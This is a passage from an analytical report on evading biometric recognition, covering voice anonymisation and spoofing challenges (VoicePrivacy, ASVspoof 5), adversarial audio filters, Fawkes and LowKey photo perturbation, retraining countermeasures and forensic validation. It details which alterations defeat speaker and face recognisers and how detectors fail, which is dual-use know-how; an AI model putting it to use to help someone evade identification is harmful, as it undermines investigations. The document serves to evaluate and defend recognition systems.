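A speaker recogniser compares embeddings of recordings, much as a face recogniser compares embeddings of photographs. Recordings of one person vary for many reasons other than disguise. A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies below about 4,000 Hz, and compression removes further detail. A recording a few seconds long contains only some of the sounds that distinguish a speaker. People also sound different when they read aloud, argue or whisper.

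People can disguise their voices without software. The speakers in *Perceptual Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Voice Disguise by Age Modification* (2018) tried to sound like an elderly person or a child. Imitating a particular person is harder. According to Europol, a human impersonator can convince listeners but generally does not fool a biometric system.

*Human and Machine Speaker Recognition Based on Short Trivial Events* (2017) measured how well people recognise speakers who use ordinary voice disguise. Listeners heard pairs of recordings, knowing that some of the voices were disguised, and judged whether both came from the same speaker. They were wrong in 94 of 198 trials (47.47%). The researchers counted only pairs from the same speaker, so this is a false non-match rate and does not show how often the listeners would have matched two different speakers.

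Two automatic recognisers did better than the listeners, but their error rates were still very high. Those recognisers are now at least nine years old, so the result is a poor guide to current products. The study also found that some speakers could hardly disguise their voices, while others did it very well. That finding is more likely to hold today, and it means that an average error rate is of little use in assessing a particular suspect.

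### The VoicePrivacy evaluations

The most thorough tests of altered voices come from privacy research. Since 2020, the VoicePrivacy initiative has invited developers to submit software that makes a recording sound like a different speaker while keeping the words intelligible. The developers want to protect people such as callers whose conversations a company analyses. The VoicePrivacy papers call anyone who tries to identify the speaker the "attacker". In forensic use that would be the police, and a high EER would mean that the person who altered the voice had succeeded.

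Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge*, defined four conditions, which differ in what the recogniser's operator knows:

| Condition | Probe | Stored recordings | Speech used to train the recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Unaltered | Unaltered | Unaltered |
| Ignorant | Altered | Unaltered | Unaltered |
| Lazy-informed | Altered | Altered by the same software | Unaltered |
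| Semi-informed | Altered | Altered by the same software | Altered by the same software |

A police search today resembles the ignorant condition. In the 2020 evaluation, EERs in that condition ranged from 22.56% to 53.37%, and the highest was no better than guessing.

The 2024 evaluation used only the semi-informed condition, in which the operator retrains the recogniser. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, describe the procedure, and *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025) explains how the recogniser changes between training and testing. The steps are these:

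1. The testers take 438 recordings of 29 known speakers and 1,496 probes from 40 speakers. All are clean recordings of people reading English audiobooks.
2. The altering software gives each probe the voice of a pseudo-speaker, which may be artificial. It either picks a new pseudo-speaker for every recording or uses the same one for all.
3. The testers run the known speakers' recordings through the same software. They have the program but do not know which random choices it made for a probe.
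4. They also alter about 104,000 training recordings of 921 other people, and train a recogniser to name the real speaker behind each one.
5. They remove the part of the recogniser that names the training speakers and keep the part that produces embeddings.
6. They average the embeddings of each known speaker's recordings and compare each probe with these averages by cosine similarity.
7. They calculate the EER from 997 same-speaker and 20,653 different-speaker comparisons, separately for women and men, and average the two.

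The table shows results for some of the systems that alter speech. In the evaluation's labels, B marks a baseline that the organisers supplied and T marks a system that a team entered.

| Alteration | EER after retraining |
|---|---|
| None (recogniser trained on unaltered speech) | 4.59% |
| Signal processing (B2) | 4.52% |
| Older voice conversion (B1) | 6.08% |
| Neural audio codec (B4) | 30.27% |
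| Newer voice conversion (T9) | 34.52% |
| Random choice between two methods (T8-5) | 41.28% |
| Complete resynthesis from the words (T8-1) | 49.53% |

B1 and B2 are updated versions of the two baselines from 2020. Retraining the recogniser removed nearly all the protection they gave. On average, the retrained recogniser was as accurate on speech altered by B2 as an ordinary recogniser is on unaltered speech. The 2020 evaluation used a different recogniser, so retraining may not account for the whole difference from the 2020 results. Still, a disguise that barely reduces a retrained recogniser's accuracy clearly leaves much of the speaker's voice in the recording.

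The newer systems resisted recognition much better. Of the 36 systems that teams entered, 28 kept the EER at 10% or more, and six kept it above 40%. T8-1 turned the speech into text and had a synthetic voice read it, so almost nothing of the original voice remained. Retraining can only teach a model to use traces of the voice that remain after the alteration.

Concealing the speaker to this degree also removed most of the emotional expression from the speech. Another model, which sorted recordings into four emotions, was right 71% of the time on unaltered speech but only 31% on T8-1's output, compared with 25% for guessing. Synthetic speech with so little expression might well make an examiner suspicious. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) allowed only automatic measurements, so the evaluation provides no evidence about what human listeners would notice.

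The averages also don't show a large difference between the sexes. On unaltered speech, the EER was 8.76% for women and 0.42% for men. B2 lowered it to 7.48% for women but raised it to 1.56% for men. The men's figures are imprecise because they come from only 449 same-speaker comparisons, 0.42% of which is about two. Still, an agency that relied on the average would conclude that B2 had no effect, when it may have made men almost four times as likely to be missed.

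### Retraining as adversarial training

The face recognition models in the earlier section on adversarial training learned from the worst change an attacker could make within a budget. The VoicePrivacy recogniser learns from the output of one program. In the notation of that section, its training objective is

min over θ and W of (1/n) Σ L( f(A(x, r)), y, W )

Here x is a training recording, y is the real speaker, and A is the altering software. The random number r determines which pseudo-speaker the software picks. The other symbols mean the same as before, with speakers in place of faces.

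Retraining on altered speech omits the inner maximum, the search for the most damaging alteration. It therefore needs no repeated gradient steps on the input, and the developer can alter the whole training set in advance. It also sets no budget for the size of the change, so the altered recording may differ from the original in almost every value, as long as A produced it. The recogniser learns to cope with A, but there is no particular reason to expect it to cope with other alterations.

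Retraining also requires the developer to reproduce the software's random choices correctly. Team T10 altered its training recordings differently from its probes, which broke the rules. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this can weaken the recogniser and make the alteration look more protective than it is. An agency that ran the right program with the wrong settings would have the same problem.

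An agency would have to alter its stored recordings as well as its training data. If it holds 100,000 recordings and suspects that the speaker used one of ten voice-changing programs, it needs a million altered copies and ten retrained recognisers. That is feasible for a serious case with a short list of suspects, but it is too much work for routine searches.

This work can be unnecessary if an evader carelessly reuses an artificial voice. According to the 2020 evaluation's organisers, earlier research had shown that when the known recordings are altered to use the same pseudo-speakers as the probes, a recogniser identifies people as well as it does from unaltered speech. The police will rarely have recordings of the evader's artificial voice labelled with the evader's name. But if someone uses the same artificial voice for a series of calls, a recogniser may be able to link them, and if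 the caller lets their identity slip in one call, that could identify them in the others.

### Stronger recognisers in the Attacker Challenge

A high EER can mean that the alteration works or that the recogniser is weak. Earlier sections described developers who tested their own defences with weak attacks, which made the defences look robust. Similarly, in the VoicePrivacy evaluations, developers of voice-altering systems have no reason to build a better recogniser, and testing against a weak one makes evasion look more effective than it is.

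The organisers had used one recogniser design with untuned settings, trained only on the altered recordings, so they held an Attacker Challenge in 2024 and 2025 in which teams tried to identify the speakers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) allowed the teams to use any extra training data and models that were openly available and declared in advance. The targets were three of the organisers' baselines and four of the six team entries with EERs above 40%. The teams received the altered probes, the original and altered versions of the known speakers' recordings and the training data, a description of each altering system and, where available, its software.

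*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 55 submissions from 11 teams. The best recognisers lowered the EERs by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of their original values. One team had the best result on six of the seven systems. It adapted a recogniser already trained on ordinary speech to the altered recordings by adding and training a small number of weights. Prior training on ordinary speech evidently helps even when the voices are disguised.

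The organisers give inconsistent figures for how much protection remained. The 2025 report gives an EER above 25% for the best altering methods. The 2026 paper says in its discussion that the EERs were 20% or higher, but in its conclusions that four leading systems ended up below 20%. The latter is probably a mistake, because those four systems started at 40.36% or more, and a reduction of at most 44% would leave at least 22.6%.

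An EER near 25% is far too high for a database search. At the equal-error threshold, a search of 10,000 stored voices would return about 2,500 strangers. If one of five suspects made the call, the recogniser would have a 75% chance of matching the caller and would also match, on average, one of the other four. That may help investigators decide whom to look at first, but a match would be weak evidence against anyone.

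A recogniser might still do better than these results. Tomashenko and colleagues cite research showing that the timing of speech can reveal the speaker even after the voice is altered, while the standard recogniser relies on the sound spectrum. The tests also scored each probe separately. An intercepted call may contain dozens of sentences from the same person, and combining them should reduce the errors that vary from one sentence to the next. However, the challenge did not include T8-1, the system with the highest EER, so there is no evidence that a stronger recogniser would do any better against complete resynthesis.

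Clean audiobook recordings also make the recogniser's task easier than recordings from a police case would. The evaluations did not systematically test noise, echo, telephone compression or people talking over each other, so the results do not show whether the gains from retraining would hold under these conditions.

### When the method is unknown

All the teams in the Attacker Challenge knew which system had altered the recordings, but most investigators would not. The available evidence on recognition without that knowledge is the ignorant condition from 2020, which produced EERs of up to 53%. That result is rather old and comes from a recogniser that had never been trained on altered speech of any kind.

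A developer could train one recogniser on the output of many voice-altering programs so that it might also handle new ones. The system T8-5, which picked one of two methods at random, provides a small test of this idea because a recogniser must handle both methods without being told which was used on a given recording. The best recogniser against T8-5 used embeddings from a model trained on a mixture of data sets and a scoring component trained on altered speech. This suggests that varied training helps, but the training data included both methods, so the result does not show whether such a recogniser would handle a third.

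A proper test would train the recogniser on speech from several altering systems and then measure its EER on speech from a system left out of training. The detectors of fake fingerprints and morphed photographs in earlier sections did much worse on types missing from their training data, and there is no obvious reason to expect voices to be different. An EER from the semi-informed condition therefore indicates what an agency might get after identifying the altering system. Before then, the EER would probably be considerably higher.

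### ASVspoof 5 and the detection of synthetic speech

If a recogniser cannot identify the speaker, a detector might still show that software altered the recording. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest public test of such detectors, which has the same name as the paper. One track tested detectors alone, and the other tested complete systems that had to accept the right speaker and reject both strangers and fakes.

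The organisers built the attacks in three stages:

1. One group of contributors built speech synthesis systems. The organisers used the resulting fakes to train substitute recognisers and detectors.
2. A second group built synthesis and voice conversion systems and tuned them against these substitutes, so that the fakes would deceive both kinds of model.
3. The tuned systems imitated the people in the test. The organisers combined some of the fakes with adversarial filters, which change the sound in ways computed to mislead a model.

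The test for detectors contained about 139,000 genuine and 542,000 fake recordings. It used 16 types of attack, none of which appeared in the training data, and seven of them used adversarial filters. Many recordings also went through the kinds of compression used in telephone calls and audio files. The genuine speech came from volunteers who had recorded audiobooks on their own equipment, so its quality varied more than that of the studio recordings in earlier editions.

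The two detectors the organisers supplied for comparison had EERs of 29% and 36%, although both had done well in earlier editions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the varied recordings and more advanced attacks were responsible. The tuning probably contributed too, since the substitute detectors included both designs.

The best entry trained only on the supplied data had an EER of 8.61%. When teams could also use outside data and pretrained models, the best EER was 2.59%. Most of the leading entries in that category used large speech models pretrained on unlabelled recordings, so training on a broad range of speech helped the detectors, as it had helped the recognisers in the Attacker Challenge.

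These figures assume that the operator can find the best threshold. The organisers also calculated the cost of errors at a threshold fixed in advance, assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that passing a fake is ten times as costly as flagging a genuine recording. The cost is

1.9 × BPCER + APCER

where 1.9 is (1/10) × (0.95/0.05). A detector that passes every recording as genuine has a BPCER of 0, an APCER of 1 and therefore a cost of 1. The winner with outside data, whose EER was 2.59%, scored exactly that. Its output ranked the recordings well, but all of its scores lay on the same side of the fixed threshold. The third-placed entry had a slightly higher EER of 3.42% and a cost of only 0.14. An agency would be better served by that entry unless it could set the winner's threshold on recordings from its own cases. The same problem of calibration affects voice comparison in court,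 where examiners report likelihood ratios.

### What the adversarial filters did

ASVspoof 5 used two kinds of filter. Malacopula makes fake speech more likely to match the imitated person, and Malafide makes it more likely to get past a detector. The organisers' recogniser had an equal error rate of 5% on genuine speech and a much higher one under attack. The voice conversion system that had been least effective against this recogniser became more effective with a Malacopula filter.

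Wang and colleagues do not break down the detectors' results by attack, so the overall EERs do not show how much the filters weakened detection. The studies that introduced the filters give some indication. *Malacopula* (2024) found that its filter made three recognisers considerably more vulnerable, including some not used to compute it, but also lowered speech quality. A standard detector still caught the filtered fakes under controlled conditions.

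*Malafide* (2023) attacked the detectors themselves. When the attacker lacked access to the target, an older detector was vulnerable throughout, while one built on a large pretrained speech model resisted the attack completely. Stronger filtering eventually distorted the fakes so much that they no longer matched the person they imitated, which limits how much filtering an impostor can use. Someone who only wants to avoid a match is limited only by the need to remain intelligible and inconspicuous.

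As in the face recognition challenge, these were transfer attacks, not adapted to the detectors that the teams entered. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) adds that the crowdsourced data may contain labelling errors and that the results are hard to reproduce because the attack methods were only partly disclosed.

### What ASVspoof 5 can tell about evasion

ASVspoof 5 mostly measures impersonation. Its fakes imitate real people, and in the track that includes a recogniser, an attack succeeds when the system accepts the fake as the person it imitates. The evaluation does not test whether a system can link a converted voice to the person who originally spoke. Purely synthetic speech has no original speaker to find, because it is generated from text.

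A detector that does well in ASVspoof 5 is still a reasonable candidate for detecting evaders who alter their speech with software. Europol notes that synthetic and converted voices can be used for impersonation or evasion, and a conversion program may leave similar traces whether the new voice belongs to a real person or to nobody. But in NIST's 2023 face tests, some detectors missed far more attacks when the aim was evasion, so an agency should not assume that a detector's ASVspoof 5 error rates apply to evasion. It could check by running the detector on the output of the VoicePrivacy systems.

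A speaker who disguises their voice without software leaves no such traces, because every sound in the recording comes from a human vocal tract. ASVspoof 5 contains no speech of this kind, so its EERs do not apply to the people in the 2017 study who fooled almost half of their listeners.

### An alarm without a name

*When Automatic Voice Disguise Meets Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) relates disguise detection to speaker recognition for simple software disguises controlled by one number, such as the size of the pitch shift. The voice is unaltered when that number is zero, so detecting a disguise only requires deciding whether it is zero. This is easier than recognising the speaker whatever the number is. The paper also presents a way to estimate the number automatically. With a good estimate, an examiner can reverse a simple alteration before searching for the speaker, so detecting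 a disguise can lead to an identification.

Neural voice conversion has no single number to estimate, so the examiner would have to work out which program altered the recording, retrain a recogniser on that program's output and compare the recording with altered versions of the stored ones. Suppose a detector catches 97% of altered recordings, the examiner identifies the right program for 80% of those, and the retrained recogniser matches the right person in 75% of the correctly identified cases but also matches a quarter of the strangers in the comparison. The whole process would then find the right person for 58% of altered recordings (0.97 × 0.80 × 0.75). Neither VoicePrivacy nor ASVspoof 5 has tested the whole process.

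As with altered photographs, most alarms will be false if few recordings are altered. Even a correct alarm is not evidence of a crime, because the VoicePrivacy systems exist to protect ordinary people.

The alarm does give the examiner a reason to look for evidence that the software did not change, such as the words spoken, background noises and telephone company records, all of which may help identify the speaker. Tomashenko and colleagues also mention research on reversible alteration, in which an authorised party can recover the original voice for an investigation. That could help when a witness or a call centre has altered a recording for privacy, but a person evading the police would have no reason to choose such a program.

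## Perturbed photographs and face recognition that changes later

Two free programs, Fawkes and LowKey, alter photographs roughly as the VoicePrivacy systems alter speech. Users run a picture through one of them before posting it online, and it changes the pixels so that face recognition no longer links the picture to them. The altered picture ends up in the gallery, perhaps years before anyone searches for the person, whereas in most of the earlier cases the evader altered the probe. The probe here is an ordinary photograph from a street camera or a phone.

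Suppose the wanted man from the first section posted an altered picture with the embedding (0, 0.28, 0.96), and a new photograph of him has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). The similarity is 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.17, below the threshold of 0.36, so the search misses him. If the gallery also holds one unaltered picture of him, (0.6, 0.8, 0), the search finds that one with a similarity of 0.96. The alteration therefore has to work on every picture of him that the searcher has.

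### How Fawkes and LowKey work

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, assumed that a company collects people's photographs from the web and trains a recogniser on them. Fawkes alters each of a user's photographs so that its embedding moves towards a different person's, within a limit on visible distortion. In what researchers call data poisoning, a recogniser trained on the altered photographs learns the wrong features for the user and fails to recognise them in new, unaltered ones.

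In their tests, at least 95% of searches with new photographs failed to identify the user. They also reported complete success against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, but that test used photographs of only one team member, 50 altered and 32 new.

Most large search systems do not train on the people in the gallery. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) therefore designed their program, in *LowKey*, to shift a picture's embedding so that it no longer matches other pictures of the same person. They tested both programs on 100 celebrities in a gallery that held 430 other celebrities and, in the Amazon test, a million further pictures. The table shows how often the services still found the right person.

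| Gallery pictures | Amazon, ranked first | Amazon, in the top 50 | Microsoft, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The top-50 column most closely resembles a police search, and Fawkes had almost no effect on those results. The comparison predates a major update to Fawkes in April 2021, so it applies only to the first version.

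LowKey was less effective on full-size photographs. In a smaller test with ten people, Amazon's service still ranked the right person in its top 50 for 32.5% of probes at the strongest alteration, compared with 98.5% for unaltered pictures. When the gallery held only five pictures of each person instead of about 17, the share fell to 11%. An agency with many pictures of a person has more chances of a match.

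### Privacy and the searcher's objection

Shan and colleagues developed Fawkes in response to companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than 3 billion online photographs without people's consent. They worry about stalkers who can identify a stranger from a single snapshot and shops that link customers' behaviour to online advertising. The ICLR blog post *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* adds the case of Madison Square Garden, a New York venue that put lawyers for people suing it on an exclusion list. People with such concerns are evaders in the technical sense, although nobody has accused them of a crime.

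However, the same alteration can prevent an investigator from identifying a suspect whose only known photographs are online. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could use Fawkes against agencies that rely on services like Clearview's, but expect it to have less effect on agencies with legal access to face images. That expectation is reasonable for arrest photographs, which officers take themselves, but less so for passport photographs that applicants upload, or for police forces that search scraped pictures.

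Both sides therefore need to know how long the protection lasts. Users had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times by April 2021, and BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* reports that it was still available several years after its release. If Fawkes fails, its users may be worse off, because some might not have posted their pictures without it.

### Retraining the recogniser on altered photographs

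Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested what a searcher can do in response. They used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity played the user. The program altered 70% of that person's photographs, which went into the gallery, and the other 30% served as unaltered probes. A search counted as an error if the most similar gallery picture showed somebody else. The results are averages over 20 users.

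In the first experiment, the searcher knows which programs people use and can run them, as anyone could. The retraining works as follows:

1. The searcher takes ordinary photographs of 265 people, none of whom is the user in the test.
2. The searcher runs them through Fawkes and LowKey to get altered versions.
3. The searcher trains an existing recogniser further, so that it names the right person from both the original and the altered photographs.
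4. The searcher uses the retrained recogniser to compute new embeddings for the whole gallery, including the user's altered pictures.

Before retraining, the recogniser made errors on 55% to 77% of searches for users with altered pictures, depending on the program, and on 8% of searches for other people. After retraining, it made no more errors for these users than for the average person, with an error rate of 5% to 8% according to ICLR Blogposts. The retraining took only 500 steps of 32 photographs each.

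As with retraining on altered speech, the result applies only to known programs. The retrained recogniser also worked on a second collection of celebrities, so it had not just memorised the first. But a gallery of 530 people is tiny by police standards, and an altered picture that ranks first in it might rank far lower among 12 million.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It found 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of its alarms were correct. Half of the test pictures were altered, so it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the unaltered ones. Even at that rate, most alarms would be false if altered pictures were rare. This hardly matters to a company that discards flagged pictures, but it matters a great deal if the police treat a flag as grounds for suspicion. The detector was also less reliable on a program it hadn't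 been trained on. A version trained only on LowKey found 44% of the pictures altered with Fawkes.

### Replacing the recogniser with another model

In the second experiment, the searcher knows nothing about the alterations and switches to another recogniser. The table gives the error rates that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues report as numbers. They adapted CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, to faces.

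| Recogniser | Gallery pictures of the user | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Celeb1M, which Fawkes 1.0 targets | Altered with Fawkes 1.0 | 100% |
| Celeb1M | Half altered with Fawkes 0.3, half with 1.0 | 6% |
| CLIP, not adapted | Unaltered | 17% |
| CLIP, not adapted | Altered with LowKey | 29% |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | Unaltered | 8% |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | Altered with LowKey | 16% |

Fawkes 0.3, the first version, substantially raised the error rate of only the recogniser it was designed against. Version 1.0 also worked on several older models but failed on CLIP and the face recogniser MagFace. The update did not help people who had already posted pictures altered with version 0.3, because Celeb1M could recognise those pictures and a search needs only one good match.

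LowKey was more effective. It worked against every conventional face recogniser in the test, including MagFace, and still doubled the error rate of the adapted CLIP model. That model was also slightly less accurate than the best recognisers on unaltered pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues blended two versions of CLIP and seem to have picked the blend that did well on both ordinary and altered pictures, which a searcher who knew nothing of LowKey could not have done on purpose.

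The experiment mainly shows that the alterations can fail on models they were not designed for. The researchers present it as evidence that protection fades with time, but MagFace appeared in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. A side experiment with general image classifiers is better evidence on whether protection fades. The researchers altered pictures to fool four models from 2015, which reduced the models' accuracy from 93% to 0%. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. On the same altered pictures, a model from December 2015 scored 36% and one from October 2020 scored 86%. The improvement was uneven, since a model from April 2020 scored 70%, below the 79% of one from 2018.

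A searcher can gain robustness without losing accuracy on ordinary pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran MagFace first and used a more robust model only when MagFace found no close match, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace on ordinary pictures and kept most of the second model's robustness. This directly supports the two-stage search suggested in the section on adversarial training, although the gallery was again small.

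### The order of moves

The more general claim in Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' work is that no program of this kind can protect its users for long. The argument runs as follows:

1. A user posts an altered picture, and the searcher copies it. The user can no longer change the copy.
2. The searcher can keep the copy and try any recogniser that appears later.
3. Faces change slowly. A recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still identify the person at 30.
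4. The alteration must therefore defeat every recogniser that the searcher tries over many years, while the searcher needs only one that works.
5. A better alteration does not help afterwards, because the searcher can ignore new pictures and rely on the old ones.

They conclude that there can be no arms race, since the user always has to commit first. UChicago CS quotes Ben Zhao, one of the developers of Fawkes, who expected short-term countermeasures but thought such tools would keep a significant role in the long run. Zhao and his colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that a later method might expose pictures altered then.

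If each new recogniser independently had a 20% chance of identifying the person, the chance of staying hidden from all five would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. Recognisers trained in similar ways tend to fail on the same pictures, so the real chance of staying hidden is probably higher. Repeated searches also produce more wrong candidates and require more computing, as described in the section on adversarial training. The agency can repeat a search only if it has kept the original images.

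Research on related protections gives some support to the argument. *Fawkes* and *LowKey* concern recognition, but other programs alter portraits so that software cannot edit them convincingly. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) reports that common image transformations can make these alterations ineffective. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), the person who wants to edit a picture likewise chooses the cleaning method after the picture is released. By contrast, *AEGIS* (2025) reports that protected 3D models of faces stayed almost unrecognisable after filtering and restoration, with an average match rate of 0.44%. The filtering and restoration methods were general-purpose, and a recogniser retrained on the protected faces would be a harder test.

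### Where a later search does not help

A later search is of little use when the decision cannot wait. Suppose a watch-list camera at a border misses 30 of 100 disguised travellers today, and next year's model would miss 10. Searching the stored images again next year would identify 20 more people, which may help an investigation, but all 30 will already have entered the country. The delay also benefits ordinary users of Fawkes, such as someone who fears a stalker with a current search app, even if an agency could identify them in five years.

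The order of moves also changes when the evader can alter their appearance for each new capture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this favours the evader, who can adapt after the agency commits to a defence. For instance, someone who wears a patterned object can choose a new one after learning that the agency has upgraded its recogniser. However, the evader cannot change a capture that is already stored, so a later recogniser may still identify them from an image that defeats today's system.

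Later recognisers cannot recover information that the alteration has removed. The argument covers pictures in which people can still recognise the user, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude programs that replace the face altogether. More accurate recognisers are also not always better at handling altered pictures. In NIST's tests, recognisers became much more accurate over seven years but hardly less vulnerable to morphs.

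Finally, the searcher must be allowed to keep the photographs in order to run a newer recognition model on them later. A law requiring prompt deletion would prevent this. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also favor legislation over better software as a way to protect privacy. ICLR Blogposts agree about the long run but want technical protection in the meantime, because laws change slowly.

Many people may already be identifiable from older, unaltered pictures, because a searcher can choose to use only photographs posted before the first of these programs appeared. In Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' tests, a single unaltered picture among the altered ones greatly weakened the protection.

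### Published success rates and faulty tests

All these results depend on how the researchers prepared the pictures. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) reviewed thirteen programs for protecting photographs, published from 2021 to 2026. None of the programs published after 2021 whose evaluation they could examine had been tested with the alignment step that real systems use. The developers had shrunk the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size or, at best, cropped it to the detector's box.

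Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the same altered files through both kinds of preparation, using 1,000 photographs and four recognisers. They computed each alteration on three recognisers and tested it on the fourth. They then computed new alterations that took alignment into account. The table shows the share of altered photographs that no longer matched the original.

| Attack | Whole photograph | Aligned face | Aligned face, attack allows for alignment |
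|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Stronger | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |

Alignment reduced the measured effect of the standard attack by 56% and that of the stronger attack by 7%. The loss occurs mainly because alignment resizes the face and samples its pixels at different positions, while cropping explains little of it. The standard attack relies on a fine pattern tuned to the original positions. Shifting those positions by half a pixel of the shrunken image reduced its effect by up to 55.5 percentage points, compared with at most 3.5 for the stronger attack.

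The preprocessing effects described in the section on the 2025 challenge can lead a tester to overestimate or underestimate the threat. A tester who used whole photographs would overstate the threat from the standard attack. A tester who then switched to aligned faces but reused the old files would conclude that the threat was small, although an evader whose software allows for alignment would succeed three times as often. LowKey already allowed for alignment in 2021.

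The thresholds were faulty too. The evaluations of ten of the thirteen programs used the same four thresholds, one for each recogniser, and none of the papers explains where they came from. They should give a false match rate of 1%, but on whole photographs they gave 2.3% to 5.4%. Whole photographs of different people share backgrounds and framing, which raises their similarity, so the threshold has to be higher.

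A threshold that is too low makes evasion look harder and impersonation look easier. For one recogniser, the inherited threshold was 0.302, but the correct one for whole photographs was 0.402. A score of 0.35 counts as a match at 0.302, so an evader with that score fails and an impostor succeeds. At 0.402 the same score is not a match, so the evader succeeds and the impostor fails. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the thresholds for two published impersonation methods, the measured success rates fell from about 30% to about 14%.

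The faulty protocol also changed the ranking of programs. TIP-IM was the only program whose original evaluation had used alignment. It succeeded in 18% of evasion attempts on whole photographs, which placed it last of four programs, but in 43% on aligned faces, which was comparable to the others.

Success rates can hide the size of such errors. If alignment raises every altered picture's similarity to its owner by 0.1, a picture that moves from 0.05 to 0.15 still evades a threshold of 0.3, while one that moves from 0.25 to 0.35 does not. The loss in the success rate depends on how many pictures start near the threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also report

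Δ = similarity on the whole photograph − similarity on the aligned face

for each altered picture and its original. A negative value means that the whole-photograph test overstates evasion. When they varied the strength of the standard attack, the loss in success rate changed by a factor of 8.2, but the average Δ changed by a factor of only 1.34. Testers can use Δ to compare two kinds of preparation without first agreeing on a threshold, although they still need success rates to estimate how many people a search would miss.

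For one set of standard attacks, the whole-photograph test predicted a 72.0% success rate against the commercial service Face++, and the aligned test predicted 13.0%. The actual rate was 13.1%. The aligned test also predicted results for Amazon's service more accurately, but its predictions were still off by an average of 24 percentage points, so a laboratory test on a substitute recogniser cannot replace a test of the product itself.

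The 56% is not a general correction factor, because it fell to 36% when Parlayıcı and colleagues prepared the attack's input differently, and one of the four recognisers often showed the opposite effect. The stronger attack comes from Parlayıcı and colleagues' own earlier work. The high success rates in the last column of the table come from recognisers that had not been retrained on the altered pictures, so they do not contradict Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' results.

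An agency that wants to know how well it can find people in altered photographs should run the files through its complete product, using attacks that account for face alignment and a match threshold set on its own images. It should then retrain the recogniser on those attacks and repeat the test with people and alterations left out of the retraining. The first test estimates how many people the agency would miss today, and the second estimates how many a later search might recover.

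## What a forensic laboratory must show before it relies on a model

A search that finds someone despite an altered photograph gives the police a lead. If the case goes to trial, prosecutors may want to present the same comparison as evidence. The tests described so far measure how often a system errs over many comparisons, but a court has to decide how much weight to give a single comparison.

### Leads and evidence

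The international standard ISO 21043, *Forensic sciences* (2025), distinguishes investigative interpretation, which helps investigators decide where to look, from evaluative interpretation, which assesses findings in light of two competing explanations.

To rely on a model for leads, an agency needs to know how often the candidate list includes the right record when someone has altered the probe and the gallery is as large as the agency's own. It also needs to know how many wrong candidates the list includes. A wrong candidate mostly takes up an examiner's time, provided that officers verify the candidate before they act.

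A court needs a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the findings are if the two samples come from one person than if they come from two. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes and the Royal Statistical Society among the bodies that support this approach. The likelihood ratio changes the odds as follows:

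prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Suppose a comparison gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If the police have only a search of 12 million records, and everyone in them is equally likely to be the source, the prior odds are about 1 to 12 million. The posterior odds are then about 1 to 12,000, so the match is only a lead. If other evidence has already narrowed the possible sources to the suspect and four other people, the prior odds are 1 to 4 and the posterior odds are 250 to 1.

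### The 2021 consensus on voice comparison

Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, set out how to decide whether a system's likelihood ratios are good enough for court. They make recommendations only, and they leave investigative use out of scope. For a single case, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The practitioner states the two propositions and the relevant population, which is the group the unknown speaker would come from if the suspect is not the speaker.
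2. The practitioner describes the conditions of both recordings, such as their length, the noise, the telephone compression and the manner of speaking.
3. The practitioner gathers pairs of recordings from known speakers. One recording in each pair resembles the questioned recording in its conditions, and the other resembles the suspect's.
4. Some of these pairs serve to fit a calibration model, which turns the system's scores into likelihood ratios.
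5. The system processes pairs from speakers who played no part in its training, without information about which pairs come from one speaker.
6. The practitioner reports the results as a graph and an error measure. If they show poor calibration, the work stops here.
7. Only then does the system compare the two recordings in the case.

In a well-calibrated system, a likelihood ratio of 100 turns up about 100 times as often among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs. The error measure, the log-likelihood-ratio cost or Cllr, penalises values that point the wrong way:

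Cllr = ½ × [ (1/Nₛ) Σ log₂(1 + 1/Λₛ) + (1/N_d) Σ log₂(1 + Λ_d) ]

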